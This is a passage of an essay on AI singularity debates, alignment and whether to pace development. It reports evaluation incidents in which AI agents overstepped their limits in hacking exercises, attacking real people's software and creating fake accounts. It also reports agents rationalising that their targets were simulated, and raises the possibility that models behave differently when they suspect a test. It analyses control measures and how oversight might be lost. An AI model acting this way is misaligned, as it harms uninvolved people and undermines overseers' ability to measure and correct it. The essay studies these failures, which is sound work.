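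Ordinary use of an AI model may be a form of merging with it, but that depends on how the model is used. A person who spends the morning asking it questions decides what to do with each answer, whereas an agent left to work overnight acts without her judgement. In 2026 Anthropic investigated test runs in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and nobody stepped in. Companies have a strong reason to delegate like this, because an agent that waits for a person can work no faster than that person. The kind of use growing fastest at AI companies therefore involves less and less merging.

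So the merger will probably come too late, at least in the form Kurzweil describes. It could come in time if AI progress stalled, if people deliberately slowed it, or if AI worked out how to build the interface. The last is quite plausible, but people would then be trusting a machine more capable than they are to redesign their brains.

### What a merger would preserve

Suppose the interface did arrive in time. Kurzweil argued in the same talk that replacing neurons with electronics would not destroy a person, provided the person's pattern survived. In his view, a person is a pattern that persists while the particles in the body constantly change, like the shape water makes as it flows past a rock.

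But he added that the pattern "evolves slowly", and a merger would change it quickly. If a person's thinking expands a millionfold, the original brain will do about a millionth of it, so what the enlarged mind wants will depend largely on how the new parts work. Merging therefore doesn't solve the alignment problem, because a company that doesn't know how to give a separate AI the goals it intends won't know how to give them to an AI inside somebody's head either.

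In the human brain, a less capable part evidently can keep setting goals for a more capable one. The cortex is far better at planning than the older structures that produce hunger and fear, yet people spend much of their intelligence on getting fed and staying safe. This offers some hope that the whole brain could do the same for machinery attached to it. However, the cortex and the older structures evolved together over millions of years, and engineers would have to arrange something similar in a decade or two. Even the original arrangement is imperfect, since people can override hunger to stick to a diet.

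A merged person could also notice that something felt wrong and stop, a safeguard that a separate machine lacks. This only works if the machine parts give her accurate information about what they are doing, and some of the evidence from 2026 on that point is discouraging.

Even a perfect merger would preserve only the aims of those who merged. Hibbard's question, "But which of us?", applies here too, because a dictator who expanded his mind a millionfold and kept his values would fit Kurzweil's description of AI that is "us".

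### Goertzel's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

If the machines are separate from people, optimists need a reason to expect them to have good values. When he was young, Yudkowsky thought intelligence was reason enough, but he later changed his mind. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was already trying to build AGI in the 1990s and was once head of research at Yudkowsky's institute, still defends a more careful version of the idea. Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to urge it to think hard about safety and perhaps stop, and also showed him a programming language Yudkowsky was designing for building AGI.

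Goertzel, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts the orthogonality thesis in theory but denies that it tells us much about the machines people will build. His argument has several parts:

- Nobody will pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Developers will start with some version of human values and a purpose of serving at least some people.
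- Among animals, intelligence and compassion go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also warmer, and people care about a wider range of creatures than other mammals do.
- Developers can influence how language models behave through training, which suggests that machines can learn values.
- A mind able to improve itself would tend towards complexity and nuance. It is unlikely to understand the universe deeply and still pursue one narrow goal.

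He is right about random minds, but the comparison with animals is weaker. Mammals look after their young and many live in groups, which could have favoured both intelligence and warmth without either causing the other. Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally intelligent, but chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups and bonobos are far more peaceful. People have extended their concern further than any other animal has, but have also built factory farms.

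Moral progress would be a better example for Goertzel. Over a few centuries, many societies turned against slavery and came to care more about strangers, partly because people argued about it. Reasoning can evidently widen what people care about. But the people who changed their minds already cared about someone, and argument led them to see that they had no good reason to exclude others. That kind of argument wouldn't work on a machine that cares only about winning at chess, because the machine has no concern for anyone that could be extended to others.

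Training can shape a model's values, which is good news for alignment. But this suggests that a model's values depend on what its developers do, much as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. It counts against a natural link between intelligence and good values, because if good values came with intelligence, developers would not have to train them in.

Goertzel also believes a machine's design matters. He does not expect scaled-up language models to become AGI, and his own companies are building a different kind of system, which he hopes will be better at reflecting on itself and acting morally. He therefore has a commercial interest in this view, though he may still be right. If language models do become AGI, this reassurance won't apply. He admits that nothing can guarantee a good outcome and that nobody can rule out AGI causing human extinction. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and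 Soares about how likely extinction is.

### What a model knew and what it did

Conversation is a poor way to tell whether an AI cares about what people value or only understands it, because questions about right and wrong test only what the model knows. Researchers learn more by comparing its answers with how it behaves when doing the right thing would mean failing at its task.

An accident occurred in July 2026 while UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could hack. In the exercises, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software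 project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This could have been an honest mistake, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it was. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and inserted up to sixteen facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it about the situation directly.

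With about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. The facts did not change its behavior, and even with all sixteen in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It complied in 22 of 25 runs, though the three attacks are still alarming. Telling the model not to attack changed its behavior far more than telling it that its target was real. That is roughly what one would expect from a system that had learned to follow instructions much better than it had learned to care about strangers. But this was a small experiment with one model in one situation.

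The model often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It concluded that he was probably an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such files. It also took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. In about one answer in six, it used the moral rule against attacking uninvolved people to justify breaking that rule, arguing that a proper exercise would never authorise such an attack, so this person must be part of the exercise.

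Järviniemi and colleagues found fifteen kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was bad. However, the researchers had no access to the training and say their evidence is indirect. People rationalise too, so a machine can resemble us without being safe. If someone merged with an AI like this, the AI might give them convincing reasons for whatever they were already doing.

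The simplest explanation for the attacks is that the testers' instructions and setup led to them. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given that UK AISI had told the model to hack something, left it connected to the internet and run it without the usual safeguards. That is a fair criticism of the test's security, but it doesn't explain why the model kept going after learning that its target was a real person.

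### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic published a similar assessment of four other incidents in September. Its models had been working on hacking exercises and believed, or at least said, that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

In July, Anthropic attributed this to the model's belief that it was in a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when they saw pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less reliably when the correct interpretation would have interfered with the task.

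The models failed in different ways. Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, and attacked much less often when researchers added hints that it didn't. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from the same point, the model usually kept attacking.

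Anthropic identified two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence, which counts against the idea that these models were secretly pursuing their own plans. These findings do less to weaken the argument for misaligned AGI, which doesn't require a secret plan. In a very small-scale example of instrumental convergence, Mythos 5 looked for money and accounts because they would help it finish the exercise, just as the theorem prover sought more computers.

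### Why later models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where a model could attack an outsider to complete a hacking exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
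| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

If intelligence brought good values, more capable models should have attacked less, but the attack rate rose with ability among OpenAI's models and also rose from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5. This may be partly because weaker models couldn't get past the obstacles, so GPT-5.5's perfect score is less impressive than Opus 5.5's. Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. No simple link between intelligence and good behaviour, positive or negative, fits all eight results.

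The improvement might come from better training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on, so some of the progress is probably real. But in Anthropic's own imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 1% or less in UK AISI's scenarios, so the rate depends heavily on the test.

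The newer models may also have been better at recognising tests. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, whereas the later Claude models raised it much more often. A model might do harm in one run out of ten when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 95% of runs, researchers will measure a harm rate of 0.5%, the same as for a model that does harm once in 200 runs whether or not it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising tests.

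GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model that attacks someone it rightly believes is imaginary may not be willing to attack a real person. But the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and the July incident shows that a model can be wrong when it claims to be in a simulation, so the result is worrying but hard to interpret.

### From current models to superintelligence

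The evidence on current models partly supports both sides. Optimists can say that within a few months, developers found a serious fault, studied it and released models that appear to have less of it. They can add that Mythos 5 went wrong partly by reasoning badly, and that a superintelligence would reason better. But better reasoning can also help someone defend a conclusion they strongly want to reach, and Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models did.

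The pessimists can say that a deployed product now shows a gap between knowing and caring, and that Anthropic's tests before release did not detect misalignment this severe. Yet the failures occurred in hacking exercises that had a clear target and no legitimate way to reach it, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. These incidents do not show that a superintelligence would want to get rid of people.

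The main difficulty is that developers could correct Mythos 5 because they still controlled it. They read its reasoning, replayed its decisions with different evidence and trained its successors differently. None of these methods is certain to work on a system much more intelligent than the people studying it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that a model's abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale".

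In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of that report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing. If they are right, these models were safe mainly because of limits that a superintelligence will not have.

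## Whether to speed up, steer or stop

If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, how fast developers remove those limits matters a great deal. People who expect much the same future have given opposite advice about the pace for more than twenty-five years.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy respected Kurzweil as an inventor and took the forecast of intelligent robots seriously, but he felt sure Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

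In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products, such as an engineered virus, can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, while a small group might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. Joy rejected defences such as Drexler's idea of a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, because they might themselves attack the biosphere. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous technologies, which he called relinquishment, even if this meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

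His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so the United States was safer if it never developed them. An international ban followed in 1972. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme, though the American reasoning never depended on the Soviets complying.

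Kurzweil replied that relinquishing technological progress would be "economic suicide", according to MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because miniaturisation in many separate projects was leading to it. A broad ban, he said, would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. He accepted narrow bans, for example on machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

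Joy quotes Kurzweil, the optimist, as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which still leaves room for a very large chance of disaster. The two men disagreed less about how dangerous the technologies were than about whether anybody could stop them.

### The case for speed

Max More, who later discussed the singularity with Kurzweil, also answered Joy. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, he called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic" and argued that enforcing it would produce a dystopia. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible still use this argument. Some of them call themselves effective accelerationists.

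They also argue that delay causes deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it could have saved. This is a serious argument, but by a rough calculation, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lose 60 million lives if a superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths. A little over eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves more than 80 million of them on average.

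Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it should favour waiting, but someone who puts the risk at half a percent should not, even if the research would remove all of it. The assumption that AI could end all death favours the accelerationists, and so does leaving out future generations, since counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. To reject waiting, accelerationists have to believe either that the risk is very small or that delay would do little to reduce it. Many believe the latter because they expect less careful developers to catch up in the meantime.

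### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident of disaster that the possible benefits hardly matter to them. In their 2025 book they call for an international treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that researchers should stop publishing ways to make AI more efficient. They say governments should be ready, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre that breaks the treaty. They would use the time gained by the treaty partly to make people more intelligent by biological means, one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity.

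These measures are drastic, but they follow from the premises. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, a ban in one country would not protect even that country. Since nobody knows how capable the first uncontrollable system would be, the limit has to be far below any plausible guess.

The restriction on research matters because a limit on chips alone would weaken every year. If software efficiency triples each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. Kurzweil's warning about driving work underground applies weakly to AI now, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. It would apply more strongly as the number of chips needed fell. More's objection also has some force, because a government would have to know a great deal about its citizens to be able to find nine unregistered chips.

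A halt on these terms makes sense for someone as confident of disaster as Yudkowsky and Soares. A person who accepts their reasoning but puts the risk at 10% might prefer measures that are easier to reverse.

### Proposals to set the pace

Many people inside the AI companies want to continue developing AI but control the speed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Pachocki of OpenAI, Legg of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

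The signatories warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to back international work on ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause.

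People with very different expectations can support a request this modest. In the comments published with the letter, Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote about capturing "the benefits of the coming intelligence explosion". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the same event to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Sutskever added that the effort had to be international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

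In September, a group of researchers made more detailed proposals. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argued that AI systems might soon automate most AI research and could then compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, along with Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. They described three risks:

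- **"Capabilities growth outpacing society's capacity to steer and adapt."** AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.
- **"Loss of oversight and control."** As people do less of the research, they lose both the chance to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also sabotage the development of its successors.
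- **"Erosion of checks on power."** A country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Inside a country, a leader who can automate the work of the state needs fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

Solving alignment would not remove the danger to checks on power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise argues that preparation has to go beyond alignment, and that people can't leave all of these problems for future AI to solve.

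Chan and colleagues want governments to do three things. They should find out what is happening inside the companies, through standard reports on how much research AI does and perhaps through on-site auditors, like the government inspectors at American nuclear power plants. They should develop ways to control an intelligence explosion, such as limits on how fast AI's abilities may rise, isolated networks for automated research, and the ability to pause particular jobs in a data centre. They should also prepare for the effects with emergency plans, better medical defences and safeguards on the government's own use of AI.

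All this has to happen in advance, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". Chan and colleagues calculate from past returns to AI research that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. At that speed, a law that took a year to pass would come into force after ten years' worth of progress.

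They admit that an explosion may never happen, and that a badly designed brake could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Reporting requirements are still worth having under almost any of these beliefs, because they impose little burden if progress turns out to be slow and would provide evidence that all sides lack. A speed limit is harder to justify in practice because it needs an agreed measure of ability, and even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could say only that progress had probably doubled.

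### What the companies' leaders say

The leaders of the AI companies expect something like a singularity and accept part of the argument about misalignment, but they are still developing advanced AI.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Much of the essay resembles Kurzweil, with progress following one smooth curve, people adapting to each new wonder, and humans merging slowly with machines. But Altman also proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. He did not say what they should do if they learned how to build superintelligence before solving alignment. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that the essay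 was meant to reassure people, when the default was "for everything to be not fine".

Eighteen months later Altman sounded more worried. In July 2026 he had said that the singularity was already here. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in a podcast released on 6 December he instead placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". He was not very confident that "nothing goes wrong for people" if a company starts full recursive self-improvement, so he expected to need "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He called this a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

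Altman thinks the limits could be temporary because people will become smarter too. This is a more cautious version of Kurzweil's merger, and it avoids the timing problem because the limits would hold AI back until people caught up. But if brain implants improve as slowly as they have so far, the limits would have to last for decades, and he did not say OpenAI would accept that.

OpenAI has shown that it can stop briefly. In a November report, "Managing frontier AI risk", it said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An eleven-day pause after a specific fault is a useful precedent, but it doesn't show that a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

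Anthropic made a conditional offer in June. In the essay that reported how much of its code Claude writes, it described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction, or AI builds its own successors. Anthropic considered a stall unlikely and thought the evidence pointed towards the second. Clark, who co-wrote the essay, had gone further a month earlier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%.

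The company said that more time would probably be good, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change who was in the lead. It said verification would be difficult because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and the chips have many legitimate uses. The arms-control treaties it took as a model needed decades to build up inspections and trust.

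Critics saw Anthropic's essay as an advertisement. The company published it days after filing to sell shares to the public, when investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He also thought there was no chance of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) similarly criticizes Altman, describing many of his statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future.

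Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, doubts that a company would choose to advertise how much damage its product can do. His *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) also mentions Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", which is unlikely to help either sell its products. People with less commercial interest in AI give similar warnings. Hinton, who has left Google, joined the calls to slow down in September. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he considers the risk of losing control significant but says that experts are only guessing at the odds.

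A warning can be both sincere and profitable. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick found both marketing and "very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay. Sincerity matters less than what a company gives up. Anthropic's promise requires no sacrifice until its rivals agree, so the company could make it whether or not it wanted a pause. OpenAI gave up eleven days of training, a small but real sacrifice. Support for strict rules that would reduce a company's own income would be better evidence than either.

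### When competition forces a start

Companies defend their speed by saying, as Vinge did in 1993, that somebody else would build the machines anyway. Conitzer uses a simple game to examine when this reasoning holds.

Two parties (companies or countries, for example) each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1. Every start also causes expected damage of r, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, to *both* parties. The table shows what one party receives.

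| What happens | Risks add up, r = 0.25 | Risks add up, r = 0.75 | Risks add up, r = 1.5 | Risks don't add up, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this party starts | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the other party starts | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 0.25, each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, and both end up better off than if neither had started. This is roughly how accelerationists see AI.

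When r is 0.75, starting is still better for each party whatever the other does. If the other starts, starting gives −0.5 rather than −0.75, and if the other doesn't, it gives 0.25 rather than 0. So both start and get −0.5, when they could have had 0 if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of how individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off.

At 1.5 the dilemma disappears, because starting does a party more harm than good. If both parties understand this, they don't need a treaty. The American decision on biological weapons fits this case, and AI would too if Yudkowsky and Soares could persuade every government that they were right.

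More generally, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − r, so it is worthwhile whenever r is below 1. If r is above 0.5, the result is worse when both parties start than when neither does. The situation is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 0.5 and 1.

The last column drops the assumption that two starts are twice as dangerous as one. If self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, a second start adds no risk. When r is 1.5, each party then does best by copying the other. Starting lowers a party's payoff from 0 to −0.5 if the other holds back, but raises it from −1.5 to −0.5 if the other has started.

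Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, but Conitzer prefers to imagine two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if he lived there alone. Once one of them does, the other may as well light some too, since the house will burn down or survive regardless. Conitzer suggests that habit could lead them to do this if they had started with tiny candles and now had only huge ones, much as AI companies have grown used to racing with weaker systems.

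He thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions. If a second start adds half as much risk as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between about 0.67 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, neither party should start, whatever the other does.

What a treaty has to do depends on which game the parties are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party would cheat even if it knew the other had stopped, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. In a Stag Hunt, a party that is sure the other has stopped has no reason to start, so reliable inspections are enough. When Anthropic writes that the incentive to cheat on a pause is "enormous" because the cheater could inherit the lead, it assumes that r is below 1, at least as the cheater sees it. Anyone who sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe whose harm is more than ten times the gain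 should put r above 1 and conclude that the lead isn't worth inheriting.

So competition makes the event unavoidable, as Vinge claimed, only if the parties think the risk is low enough. But it may be enough for one of them to think so. Conitzer's game gives both parties the same r, whereas real developers disagree. Suppose one puts r at 0.25 and the other at 1.5, and the risks aren't additive. The confident party starts whatever the other does, and the worried one then joins in because the danger already exists.

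The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will judge the risk acceptable. Besides the large companies, Conitzer lists four start-ups that work on self-improvement, including Recursive. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of judging the risk acceptable, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them did. This is a better argument for Vinge's conclusion than the one he gave. It also implies that a pause depends most on the developers who are least worried about the risk. Governments would have to persuade those developers or stop them by law.

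Conitzer does not think anyone can yet estimate r. In October 2026 he attended a meeting held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which starting self-improvement would make sense. The group filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, from repairing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the suggestions differed so much because people were imagining different results. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, others machines that build their own factories, and others minds that no human could understand. Anthropic says that a credible pause needs specified conditions for ending it. If a small group of experts who all distrust self-improvement can't agree on what would make it safe, rival companies and governments may find it harder to agree on when to restart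 than on when to stop.
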